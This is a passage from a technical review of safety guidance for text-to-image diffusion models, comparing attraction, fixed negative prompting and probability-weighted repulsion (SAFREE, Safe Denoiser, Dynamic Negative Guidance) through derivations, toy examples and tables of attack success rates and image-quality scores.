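$$s_+ - s_0 = q_-(s_+ - s_-) + q_n(s_+ - s_n).$$

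The second part pulls the sample away from unlabelled content, most of which is harmless. Where $q_n$ is large, this part dominates and attraction no longer points along $s_+ - s_-$.

Take $q_+ = 0.09$, $q_- = 0.01$ and $q_n = 0.90$, with scores $s_+ = (1,0)$, $s_- = (0,1)$ and $s_n = (0,0)$. Attraction gives

$$s_+ - s_0 = (0.91,\,-0.01),$$

while contrast gives $s_+ - s_- = (1,-1)$. The unsafe condition pulls upward, and attraction barely resists it. Raising the attraction weight to 100 produces a downward push of 1, but with a sideways push of 91. No weight can fix this, since a weight changes only the length of the vector. This is the strongest theoretical reason to add repulsion: the unsafe score supplies a direction that attraction doesn't contain.

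The densities show the same thing. For example, a labelled safe image might have $q_+ = 0.99$ and $q_- = 0.0099$, and an unlabelled one $q_+ = 0.01$ and $q_- = 0.0001$. At $w = 1$, attraction weights the first 99 times as heavily as the second, although the second is even less likely to be unsafe. Contrast weights them equally because it uses only the ratio $q_+/q_-$, which is 100 for both.

Text prompts fit the two-class picture even less well. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that for an open-ended text concept, "not this concept" is not one coherent class. The probability that a sample lacks the concept then depends on an arbitrary choice of alternative. Text conditions are also not mutually exclusive, as Chang and colleagues stress, so one image can satisfy both the positive and the negative prompt. The contrastive direction can still be useful in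 these cases, but $1/(1-r)$ no longer measures its strength relative to attraction.

### When repulsion adds little

In the two-class case, repulsion adds little for samples that are almost certainly unsafe. At $r = 0.05$, contrast is only 5% stronger than attraction at the same weight, because attraction is already near full strength. Repulsion strengthens guidance most for samples that were probably safe anyway. It helps most between these extremes, for instance early in sampling, when $r$ is high but the sample could still turn out unsafe.

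Repulsion is also weak when the positive and negative predictions are nearly the same, whatever the value of $r$. This happens when the positive condition is itself unsafe, such as an adversarial user's prompt. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. They measured the distance between Stable Diffusion's predictions for the user's prompt and for a negative prompt. The distance was below 1.0 with probability 0.39 for adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell set, and 0.10 for harmless ones.

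If the two predictions coincide, the contrastive term is zero at any weight. The replacement form then reduces to $s_-$, the prediction for the content the sampler should avoid. The equal-weight form reduces to $s_0$, which is why Jain and colleagues prefer it. For such prompts, the third network evaluation provides a safer fallback but does not strengthen the repulsion.

### Adding repulsion to SAFREE

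The most direct test starts from SAFREE, which pulls toward a filtered version of the user's prompt, and adds a repulsive term. Kim and colleagues did this with their Safe Denoiser, which pushes the clean estimate away from a weighted average of unsafe example images. In terms of scores, the combination is

$$s_0 + w\,(s_+ - s_0) - w_-(x)\,(s_- - s_0),$$

the general contrastive form with a repulsion weight that varies from sample to sample. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 515 unsafe images, and counted an attack as successful when NudeNet gave nudity a probability above 0.6.

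| Adversarial prompts | SAFREE alone | SAFREE with Safe Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | 60.1% | 46.9% |

The added term lowered the attack success rate on all three sets. The first two sets are small. With one image per prompt, successful attacks on Ring-A-Bell fell from 22 to 10. On harmless captions, the FID improved from 25.3 to 22.6 and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.0 to 30.7. Kim and colleagues suggest that the term restores some of the variety that strong guidance removes, but caution that small FID gains may not be visible.

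On MMA-Diffusion they also tested repulsion without SAFREE, which completes a two-by-two comparison:

| | Without SAFREE | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Without Safe Denoiser | 96.2% | 60.1% |
| With Safe Denoiser | 63.3% | 46.9% |

Each method alone removed roughly a third of the successful attacks, and the combination removed about half. If each had cut the attack success rate by the same proportion regardless of the other, the combination would have lowered it to about 40%. The two methods therefore stop some of the same attacks, but neither makes the other redundant.

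This comparison tests SAFREE with and without an added term on the same model, prompts and detector, but it is a weaker test of repulsion in general because the term also draws on 515 unsafe images that SAFREE never uses. Using more images lowered the attack success rate further. The images also helped Safe Latent Diffusion, which already pushes away from unsafe text. When Kim and colleagues added the same term to it, the rate on MMA-Diffusion fell from 88.1% to 48.1%. They attribute this to the prompts, which contain little explicit nudity for a text-based method to detect. Much of the benefit on that set therefore probably comes from having examples of unsafe images rather than from repulsion itself.

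Safe Denoiser also varies its repulsion weight, turning repulsion off when a sample looks safe enough. Fixed equal-weight contrast would push hardest, relative to attraction, on those same samples. The experiment therefore supports selective repulsion, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight would do as well, or whether SAFREE with a larger attraction weight would have caught up.

Gains were smaller on CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of inappropriate content. Kim and colleagues used Q16, an image classifier, to measure the average probability of inappropriate content. Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered this average from 0.153 to 0.144. The probability fell from 0.183 to 0.153 for self-harm and from 0.206 to 0.185 for violence, but rose from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity and from 0.150 to 0.159 for shocking content. One repulsive term built from 3,000 mixed images evidently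 does not help every category. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate for Ring-A-Bell was 30.4% without a safeguard, 27.8% with SAFREE and 20.3% with Safe Denoiser, but it is unclear from the last row's label whether SAFREE was also active.

### SAFREE against negative prompting

Other experiments treat attraction and repulsion as rivals. Choi and colleagues compared SAFREE with negative prompting, which here means the user's unfiltered prompt plus a fixed repulsion from phrases such as "Nudity" and "Sexual Acts". Both methods know the unsafe concept only through text, so neither has the extra information that images give Safe Denoiser. They do differ in their positive prompt, however, so this is not a test of SAFREE with repulsion added. The attack success rates for nudity, with SAFREE first and negative prompting second, were:

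| Model and sampler | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, random | 52.9% / 33.8% | 27.5% / 18.3% | 61.1% / 45.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, deterministic | 37.7% / 29.8% | 22.5% / 14.1% | 59.1% / 59.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, random | 43.7% / 20.5% | 23.2% / 14.1% | 17.9% / 6.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, random | 24.5% / 13.9% | 31.7% / 20.4% | 13.1% / 9.0% |

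Negative prompting did better than SAFREE in eleven of the twelve comparisons, even though it was also pulling toward the adversarial prompt. The exception was MMA-Diffusion with the deterministic sampler, where the two were about equal. In all four setups, harmless images matched their captions slightly less well with negative prompting than with SAFREE. The gap was widest for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the random sampler, where the CLIP scores were 30.5 for negative prompting and 31.1 for SAFREE.

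For content other than nudity, the advantage largely disappeared. On three sets of adversarial prompts for violence, SAFREE let through 74.0%, 61.2% and 69.6% of attacks, while negative prompting let through 76.0%, 62.8% and 74.4%. After each method was applied to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o still recognised the style in 40% of the images. Thirty people recognised it slightly less often with negative prompting (37.6% of the images) than with SAFREE (41.8%).

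Jain and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the replacement form of contrastive guidance. The attack success rate was again lower with repulsion than with SAFREE on P4D (24.0% against 40.8%) and on the three versions of Ring-A-Bell (between 17.9% and 34.7%, against between 35.8% and 55.8%). On MMA-Diffusion it was higher with repulsion (44.4% against 36.4%). For violence, fixed repulsion lowered the rate only from 99.6% to 94.8%, though Jain and colleagues regard their violence results as merely indicative because the detector is unreliable.

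TraSCE, the paper's own method, uses the equal-weight form. It cut the rate to between 1% and 2.1% on Ring-A-Bell and to 16.6% on MMA-Diffusion, far below both competing methods. But TraSCE also adjusts the noisy sample at every step, so we can't tell from these figures how much the equal-weight form contributes.

Kim and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both report a rate of about 60% for SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion, but Jain and colleagues report 36% with the same image model. In each study that compares the two methods, the evidence on nudity favours repulsion on most prompt sets.

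### Comparisons on harmless prompts, and in training

Safety benchmarks mostly measure how well a method blocks attacks. Chang and colleagues instead built a test from harmless image-editing prompts, in which the positive and negative prompts overlap without contradicting each other. A vision-language model judged whether each image followed the positive prompt and left out the negative one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fixed-weight repulsion left less of the negative prompt in the image than SAFREE did (0.085 against 0.091), but it also followed the positive prompt less well (0.798 against 0.827). SAFREE satisfied both prompts more often, in 74.7% of cases against 73.0%. The ordering was the same on Stable Diffusion XL. These differences are small, and the test again compares competing methods, so it shows a trade-off between removal and fidelity but doesn't isolate the effect of adding repulsion.

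Chang and colleagues' other test is closer to the two-class setting. They chose 100 pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies, and guided samples toward one class and away from the other. With fixed weights, 99.96% of the samples avoided the unwanted class, but only 49.6% belonged to the wanted one. This setup would be good for measuring what repulsion adds, but all five methods in the main comparison use it, so we can't tell how many samples would have avoided the unwanted class with attraction alone.

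*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) offers a more distant parallel, from training. It fine-tunes an image model with a reward computed from CLIP embeddings. When the reward used only positive examples as reference points (100,000 of them), the model's mean unsafe score stayed at 0.816. The score was 0.246 with a reward that also used negative examples, and 0.002 with the method's own reward, which steers along a direction from unsafe to safe. The 0.246 run used 7,000 positive prompts and the 0.002 run used a different reward formula, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the negative examples.

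## Overcorrection and how it shows

A fixed repulsion weight acts on every sample, including those that were already safe, and the push can grow as a sample moves away from the unsafe class. Too much repulsion produces samples unlike anything in the data, reduces variety, makes images depart from the user's prompt, and changes content that was never unsafe. Large attraction weights cause some of the same problems through a different mechanism.

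### When the target is no longer a density

Suppose the model's outputs follow $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unsafe ones among them follow $N(0,1/4)$, so that unsafe outputs cluster in the middle. The target density of repulsion-only guidance, $p(x)/p(c_- \mid x)^w$, is then proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)^{1+w}}{p(x \mid c_-)^w} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1+w)\,x^2}{2} + \frac{4w\,x^2}{2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-3w)\,x^2}{2}\right).$$

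This is a Gaussian with precision (the reciprocal of the variance) $1-3w$. Its variance is 2.5 at $w = 0.2$ and 10 at $w = 0.3$. At $w = 1/3$ the precision is zero and the function is flat, so its integral is infinite and it can't be normalized into a probability density. At higher weights the function rises with distance.

Exact removal would change the distribution much less than repulsion does. If 10% of the outputs are unsafe, the remaining 90% have a variance of 1.08, and 0.3% of them lie more than 3 units from the centre. With repulsion at $w = 0.2$, 5.8% of the target density lies more than 3 units from the centre.

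The scores are $s_0 = -x$ and $s_- = -4x$, so the push is

$$-w\,(s_- - s_0) = 3wx.$$

The push is zero at the centre, where an output is most likely to be unsafe, and it grows without limit on either side. At $x = 2$, an output has only a 0.05% probability of being unsafe, yet the push is $6w$.

Koulischer and colleagues found the same pattern in two dimensions, with one data point to avoid and two to keep. The repulsive term was weak near the unwanted point and strong near the two wanted ones. It did push samples toward the wanted points, which explains why negative prompting works at all. They warn against reading too much into such simple examples, since the method has proved useful on real images.

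They also give a more general reason why the target may not exist. Dividing by $p(c_- \mid x)$ fails wherever this probability is zero. A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse, because an ideal one would assign zero to every clearly safe image once little noise is left.

A real sampler still produces finite samples, because the target is valid at high noise levels, where the base and unsafe densities nearly coincide. In the example above, the deterministic sampler has an exact solution, and its outputs have variance $4^w$. The outputs don't change abruptly at $w = 1/3$, where their variance is 1.6, but at $w = 5$ their standard deviation is 32 times the base model's.

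The weight at which the target breaks down also depends on the unsafe class. It is $1/3$ for an unsafe variance of $1/4$, 1 for a variance of $1/2$, and 9 for a variance of $0.9$. A developer therefore can't reuse a weight from one concept on another and expect the same effect. In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) make a similar criticism of existing repulsive methods in general, that their strength settings do not correspond to any property of a stated target density.

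### Samples outside the data, and lost variety

Chang and colleagues demonstrate the first kind of damage on a toy dataset with red and blue classes in three clusters, two entirely blue and one mixed. Repulsion from red moved both blue clusters completely away from their original positions, though it should have left them alone because they contain nothing red.

Repulsion can also distort the balance among harmless outputs. When Koulischer and colleagues removed the digit 0 from a model of handwritten digits, the model generated too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s, which look more like it. Their method weakens the push when a sample is unlikely to be unsafe, so an adaptive weight does not fully prevent this distortion.

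In text-to-image models, repulsion usually accompanies a strong pull toward the prompt, and that pull also reduces variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) varied the attraction weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5. As the weight rose, recall fell, and so did the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. The common replacement form, $s_- + w(s_+ - s_-)$, controls both weights with $w$, so a user who raises $w$ to repel harder also strengthens the pull and loses variety.

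Strong guidance early in sampling reduces differences between samples in the overall image, while strong guidance late reduces differences in fine detail, according to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025). For a prompt describing a futuristic city, a schedule with strong late guidance produced nearly identical flying cars across samples. The mean squared difference between samples was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under constant guidance.

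### Departure from the prompt

A user who asks for a harmless picture should get the same picture with or without the safeguard. Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 harmless captions. Negative prompting lowered the CLIP score from 31.10 to 30.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a random sampler, from 32.13 to 31.71 on Stable Diffusion XL, and from 31.90 to 31.72 on Stable Diffusion 3. These drops are small, but a few images could be badly altered without changing the average much.

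Safe Latent Diffusion, which varies its repulsion weight but lets the developer choose an overall strength, lost less than this at its medium setting and more at the two higher ones:

| Setting | CLIP score, harmless captions | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, UnlearnDiff | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31.10 | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| Medium | 30.83 | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
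| Strong | 30.11 | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% |
| Max | 29.31 | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% |

At its highest setting, the method lost 1.8 points of CLIP score and still let through most attacks in the P4D and MMA-Diffusion sets. Negative prompting blocked far more attacks on all three sets with a smaller loss, so better safety does not always require a larger departure from the prompt. The same push can be too strong for harmless prompts and too weak to stop adversarial ones.

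Samples can lose the wanted content even when repulsion succeeds. In the ImageNet test, nearly all samples avoided the unwanted class, but only half belonged to the wanted one.

### Changes to content that was never unsafe

If a negative prompt names something that the image would not have contained anyway, it should have no effect. Koulischer and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2. They used ChatGPT to write five prompts for scenes that would very probably include certain objects without naming them, and confirmed on small batches of images that the objects appeared. Each scene had one negative prompt naming the implied objects and another naming something unrelated:

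| Scene | Related negative prompt | Unrelated negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval feast | Chalices, candles | Kids playing football |
| English breakfast | Egg, sausage | The view of a skyline |
| Dinner table | Flowers, wine glasses | A person wearing sunglasses |
| Art workshop | Paintbrush, canvases | A bicycle in the rain |
| Antique store | Lamps, old books | An electric toothbrush |

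They generated one image without a negative prompt, one with the related prompt and one with the unrelated prompt, all from the same starting noise. They compared each of the last two with the first using the cosine similarity of the images' CLIP embeddings. This differs from the CLIP score, which compares an image with its text. They averaged over 32 images and repeated this at several repulsion weights.

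Ideally, the unrelated prompt leaves the similarity at 1 while the related one lowers it. Their summary measure is the difference between the two:

$$Q = \text{similarity}_{\text{unrelated}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{related}}.$$

They fitted a straight line to each scene's results and computed $Q$ at the middle of the range of similarities the related prompt produced. A high value means repulsion changes images only when there is something to remove.

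For fixed-weight negative prompting, the five values were −0.015, 0.003, 0.017, 0.016 and 0.041. They average 0.012 (the paper prints 0.007), so an unrelated negative prompt altered the images almost as much as a related one. The negative value came from the medieval feast, where "Kids playing football" changed the images more than "Chalices, candles" did. In the examples shown, the football prompt removed all the people from the hall, probably because it contains the word "kids". In the English breakfast example, a negative prompt for a skyline changed a teacup.

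Koulischer and colleagues' adaptive method scored between 0.018 and 0.080, averaging 0.052, and beat negative prompting on every scene. In the images they inspected, both methods removed the related objects about equally well.

The test is small, and the researchers call their text-to-image results no more than promising. They tuned the adaptive method's settings separately for each prompt. No detector checked whether the named objects had gone, so a low similarity shows only that the image changed. The egg may have disappeared, or the whole table may have. The researchers also chose the unrelated prompts themselves, and the football prompt overlaps with the scene of a hall full of people. The images made with unrelated negative prompts still matched their scenes, so the test documents needless change, a milder fault than a ruined picture. It also involves no unsafe content.

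Removing one art style can also appear to damage others, depending on the judge and the style removed. When Choi and colleagues used negative prompting to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's accuracy in recognising four other painters' styles fell from 90% to 74%, while that of thirty human judges went from 80% to 82%. When the style removed was that of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, GPT-4o's accuracy on unrelated styles barely changed (64% before, 65% after).

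### Attraction overshoots too

Attraction always has a valid target density, because it multiplies the base density by a factor that never exceeds 1, but its samples can still end up in the wrong place. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues prove this in *What does guidance do?* (2024) for two equally common classes on separate intervals, such as [1, 2] and [−2, −1].

Every point in this example belongs to one class with certainty. Tilting by the classifier's probability therefore changes nothing, and the target for the right-hand class is the unchanged conditional density at every weight of 1 or more. That density covers the whole interval from 1 to 2, but as the weight grows, the deterministic sampler's samples concentrate at the far edge, near 2. For sufficiently large weights, the probability of a sample ending outside this edge region falls exponentially with the weight, although the region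 narrows only slowly. The proof assumes perfect scores, so network errors are not the cause.

The cause lies at high noise levels, where the two classes overlap. A sample there could still belong to either class, so attraction is strong and pushes it far beyond the interval. As the noise falls, the sample clearly belongs to the right-hand class and attraction fades. The ordinary conditional score then pulls the sample back, and it stops at the first part of the class it reaches, the edge furthest from the other class.

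Overlapping Gaussians have no edge for samples to return to. For means of 1 and −1 and variance 1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that almost all samples land beyond roughly $\sqrt{w}$ when the guidance weight $w$ is large. At $w = 10$, the deterministic sampler's median output is about 3.6, whereas the target density has a mean of 1.84.

Their third theorem allows for errors in the scores. For any nonzero level of average error, they construct two classes and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which a large enough weight sends almost every sample outside the data. The errors are far out in the tails, where a network has almost no training examples to learn from. An unguided sampler would rarely reach these regions, but a strongly guided one passes through them as it moves away from the data and then fails to return. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that any particular trained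 network has errors there.

They also saw the turning back in experiments on a mixture of two uniform squares and on handwritten digits, where guided paths swung out and returned at high weights. In both cases, the best-looking samples came from $w = 4$, the largest tested weight at which the path did not noticeably turn back. On ImageNet they saw no such return, even at $w = 25$, and suspect this is because its classes overlap too much. Pixel values there strayed further outside the valid range of 0 to 255 as the weight rose. Samples looked best to them at $w = 5$, the largest weight that kept the values in range.

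These theorems concern two classes in one dimension, with very large weights. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) treats many classes in high dimensions and finds that samples concentrate at the edge only for what it calls surface classes. Two classes on a line are both surface classes, so the earlier result applied to both.

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance reproduces the right distribution when the dimension is infinite or sufficiently high, and that overshoot and reduced variance are effects of finite dimension. Images have many dimensions, but apparently not enough to remove the problem, given the measured loss of recall in Stable Diffusion.

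In the most recent theory, by Pfrommer and colleagues, overshoot keeps growing with $w$, but there is a limit to how much variety is lost as samples concentrate around a single output. When they raised the weight in real image models up to 12, samples moved along the predicted directions and showed no net shift along random ones. That limit depends on their assumption that the conditional and unconditional clusters have the same width. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, where the unconditional density is wider, the deterministic sampler loses nearly all variety at $w = 8$.

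### What the measures miss

An unsafe rate measures how often a detector flags images, not how good the images are. Choi and colleagues call an image unsafe when NudeNet gives it a score above 0.6, so a smear of colour and a portrait of a clothed person both count as safe. A sampler that returned pure noise for every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero.

The quality measures do not detect this, because researchers usually compute them on different prompts. In the same experiments, the attack success rate comes from adversarial prompts, while the CLIP score and FID come from harmless captions, so nobody measures the quality of the images made from adversarial prompts. That may not matter when the user is an attacker, but some legitimate prompts resemble attacks, such as requests for a classical nude or a medical illustration, and damage to those images would go unrecorded.

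FID has a different weakness, which is that it combines image quality and class balance in one number. In their experiments on removing a class, Koulischer and colleagues compared 10,240 generated images with the training images, excluding the forbidden class. A method that drew flawless digits but too many 1s would have a worse FID, as would one that drew blurred digits. They therefore measured balance separately, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the generated classes and an even mix of the allowed ones.

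FID also depends on the reference images. Choi and colleagues compute it against images from the original, unguarded model instead of real photographs, so their FID measures how much a safeguard changes the output, whether for better or worse. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, negative prompting scored 51.7 and SAFREE 55.8. These scores can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' FID of about 25 for SAFREE, because the two studies used different set-ups.

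A method can raise the CLIP score and still have a poor FID. In Choi and colleagues' test, CA, which retrains the model to erase a concept, had a CLIP score of 31.60, above the original model's 31.10, but its FID of 56.2 was worse than negative prompting's. Its images matched their captions at least as well as before but differed from those the original model would have made. Whether that difference counts as damage depends on what the developer promised to preserve.

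### Comparing methods along a curve

Almost any repulsive method can lower its unsafe rate by pushing harder, but this usually lowers quality too. A single result for each method therefore reflects the chosen strength as much as the method itself. If one method has an unsafe rate of 5% and an FID of 40, and another has 10% and 30, either could be better when both are tuned to the same unsafe rate.

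Setting the weights equal does not solve this. In their class-removal experiments, Koulischer and colleagues used weights of about 0.5 for negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, but about 5 for their adaptive method, which multiplies the weight by a factor that is often small.

A fair comparison varies each method's strength and plots quality against the unsafe rate. One method is clearly better only if it has higher quality at every unsafe rate of interest. The ranking can change with the level of safety, as it did in Koulischer and colleagues' results for removing aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Safe Latent Diffusion with a low activation threshold had the better FID at low levels of safety, for instance when the share of images showing aeroplanes fell from 10% to 3%, but their adaptive method was better at high levels.

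Choi and colleagues plot the CLIP score on harmless captions against the attack success rate averaged over three sets of adversarial prompts. With negative prompting, a stronger push blocks more attacks but also makes images match harmless captions less closely. Takagi and Sugiyama draw separate curves for quality, bias in the distribution and variety, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. The curves still depend on the detector, so someone needs to look at the images at low unsafe rates to check that they are safe rather than merely spoiled.

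## Repulsion weighted by the probability that a sample is unsafe

A fixed repulsion weight can push hardest on samples that are already far from the unsafe content. Koulischer and colleagues designed Dynamic Negative Guidance to push harder when the current noisy sample has a higher probability of becoming an unsafe output. They derived this dependence from a different target density.

### From the target to the odds

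At $w = 1$, repulsion-only guidance divides the base density by $p(c_- \mid x)$. Dynamic Negative Guidance instead multiplies it by the probability that the output is not unsafe:

$$p(x)\,\big(1 - p(c_- \mid x)\big) = p(x) - p(c_-)\,p(x \mid c_-).$$

The right-hand side is the base distribution with the unsafe outputs removed. The factor never exceeds 1, so the target always has finite total mass.

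This target also gives the sampler the right score at every noise level, which the tilted densities behind classifier-free guidance do not. Adding noise to a difference of densities adds it to each term separately, so the noised target is exactly $p_t(x)(1 - p_t(c_- \mid x))$. Choi and colleagues prove this for the version that includes a user's prompt. The sampler would therefore reach its target if the scores and probabilities were exact and the steps were very small.

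Write $u$ for $p_t(c_- \mid x)$, the probability that the noisy sample is unsafe. The correction to the score is the gradient of $\log(1-u)$:

$$\nabla \log(1-u) = -\frac{\nabla u}{1-u} = -\frac{u}{1-u}\,\nabla \log u.$$

By Bayes' rule, $\nabla \log u = s_- - s_0$, so the guided score is

$$s_0 - \frac{u}{1-u}\,(s_- - s_0).$$

This is the repulsion-only formula with the fixed weight replaced by the odds that the sample is unsafe.

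If every output is either safe or unsafe, then $u = 1-r$, where $r$ is the safe posterior. The two-class identity gives $s_0 - s_- = r\,(s_+ - s_-)$, and the repulsive term becomes

$$\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot r\,(s_+ - s_-) = (1-r)(s_+ - s_-) = s_+ - s_0.$$

With exact odds, this repulsion is therefore identical to attraction toward the safe class at $w = 1$, and the guided score is $s_+$. The method adds nothing if the model already has a good safe label, but it is useful when the model can make a prediction for the unsafe condition and not for "everything else".

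Take again the base distribution $N(0,1)$ with an unsafe $N(0,1/4)$ inside it, which now holds a quarter of the mass. For clean outputs,

$$u(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid c_-)}{p(x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-1.5x^2}.$$

As before, a fixed weight of 1 pushes outward with strength $3x$. The adaptive method multiplies this by the odds:

| $x$ | Probability unsafe | Odds | Adaptive push | Fixed push, $w = 1$ |
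|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.126 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.007 | 6 |

The adaptive push peaks near $x = 0.45$ and is almost zero by $x = 2$. Both pushes are zero at the centre because the example is symmetric. The adaptive target has a variance of 1.25, so it is only slightly wider than the base distribution.

### Estimating the probability during sampling

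The sampler has no direct access to $u$. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it from the sampler's steps, using predictions already computed for guidance, so the estimate requires no further network evaluations.

The estimated probability that a sample is unsafe starts at the share of the model's outputs that are unsafe, because pure noise carries no information about the final class. If the unsafe class is one of ten equally common digits, this prior is 0.1.

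A random sampler such as DDPM then draws each new sample $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian. The unconditional prediction gives this Gaussian a mean $\mu_0$, and the unsafe prediction gives it a different mean, $\mu_-$, with the same variance $\eta_t^2$. Once the sampler has drawn $x_{t-1}$, the method compares how probable that point is under each Gaussian, and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule:

$$\log u_{t-1} = \log u_t - \frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_- \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{2\eta_t^2}.$$

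The estimate rises if the new point is closer to the unsafe mean than to the unconditional one, and falls otherwise. For example, in one dimension with $\mu_0 = 0$, $\mu_- = 0.2$, $\eta_t = 0.5$ and a current estimate of 0.1, a step to 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.117, and a step to −0.3 lowers it to 0.073. A single step provides little evidence, but the changes add up over the run.

Three adjustments make the estimate usable in practice. A temperature multiplies the change at every step, so values above 1 make the estimate react more strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes. An offset adds a small constant to $\log u$ at every step. Choi and colleagues used 0.004, which multiplies the estimate by about 1.2 over their 50 steps. Clamping keeps the estimate, or the resulting weight, below a maximum. This is needed because the approximate update can push $u$ above 1, where the odds turn negative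 and repulsion becomes attraction.

The update also needs a sampler that adds noise, because the formula divides by $\eta_t$, which is zero in a deterministic sampler. Even with noise, the true distribution of $x_{t-1}$ is only approximately Gaussian when steps are large. Takagi and Sugiyama object that the resulting bias has no known bound.

They also measured how much the estimate costs, on random mixtures of twelve Gaussian clusters in three dimensions, three of which the sampler had to avoid. An oracle sampler used the true score of the remaining distribution. The leak is the average probability that a generated sample belongs to the avoided clusters, and the Wasserstein distance compares the samples with the correct distribution. Both are averages over 50 random layouts:

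| Guidance | Leak | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Fixed weight 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Adaptive, multiplier 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive, multiplier 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |

With exact odds, the adaptive method at a multiplier of 1 would match the oracle. With estimated odds, it nearly matches the oracle in distance but leaks about four times as much, presumably because of errors in the estimate. Doubling the multiplier removes most of the leak but leaves the samples almost as far from the correct distribution as unguided ones. Fixed weights do much worse, moving samples far from the clusters they should have kept.

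The estimate is easiest to inspect in models of text. In *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) applied the method to discrete diffusion models, which generate token sequences by filling in masked positions or replacing random tokens. On short artificial sequences, the estimate matched the exact probability. They then had a language model write sentences about beverages and tracked the estimated probability that each sentence was about wine. Filling in the word "wine" typically raised the estimate about tenfold, while "syrup" cut it by a factor of more than 200.

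### Removing a class

In 2024, Koulischer and colleagues ran their main experiments on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and on CIFAR-10, removing one class from an unconditional model. They concluded that Dynamic Negative Guidance was safer, kept the remaining classes better balanced and produced better images than fixed-weight negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion. However, Safe Latent Diffusion had the better FID on CIFAR-10 at low levels of safety.

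At a prior of 0.1 the odds are 0.11, so a multiplier of about 5 gives a starting adaptive weight of about 0.56, close to the fixed weights of the other methods. The weight then grows if the forbidden class emerges and shrinks if it does not.

With a multiplier of 5, however, the sampler no longer targets the exact distribution. By the two-class identity, this amounts to guiding toward the remaining classes at $w = 5$, which favours samples that differ most from the forbidden class while still noisy. This probably contributed to the surplus of 1s and 7s when Koulischer and colleagues removed the digit 0. The exact method would have left the other digits in their original proportions.

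The discrete version gave similar results in 2026. When Koulischer and colleagues kept discrete models of MNIST from generating a chosen digit, the adaptive weight gave a better trade-off between FID and the share of forbidden digits than a fixed weight, but it required tuning one more parameter. Samples that would have been 1s mostly became round digits such as 0 and 9.

They also removed families of antibody sequences, which differ greatly in frequency. Nearly 95% of the sequences belong to three of the seven families, so a weight suitable for a common family may be wrong for a rare one. They tuned a fixed weight for each case and then tried it on the other, while the adaptive method used the same settings for both. The Fréchet Protein Distance (FPD) is the counterpart of FID for proteins, here measured against the sequences that should remain:

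| Guidance | Common family: share left | Common family: FPD | Rare family: share left | Rare family: FPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.174 | 3.2% | 0.007 |
| Fixed, tuned for common family | 1.3% | 0.104 | 0.2% | 0.326 |
| Fixed, tuned for rare family | 18.6% | 0.084 | 1.7% | 0.020 |
| Adaptive | 1.0% | 0.074 | 1.6% | 0.010 |

The prior explains why one setting could serve both families. If the prior equals a family's unguided share, the odds start at 0.39 for the common family and 0.03 for the rare one, so the push against the common family starts about twelve times as strong. In the table, the adaptive method only halved the rare family, which is a drawback for safety work because unsafe content is usually rare. The stronger fixed weight nearly eliminated the rare family but did much more damage to the other sequences.

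### Text prompts

A text-to-image sampler starts from the user's prompt, so $u$ becomes the probability that an image made for that prompt is unsafe. If $s_p$ is the score under the user's prompt and $s_{p,-}$ the score under the prompt and the unsafe concept together, the guided score is

$$s_p - \lambda\,\frac{u}{1-u}\,(s_{p,-} - s_p),$$

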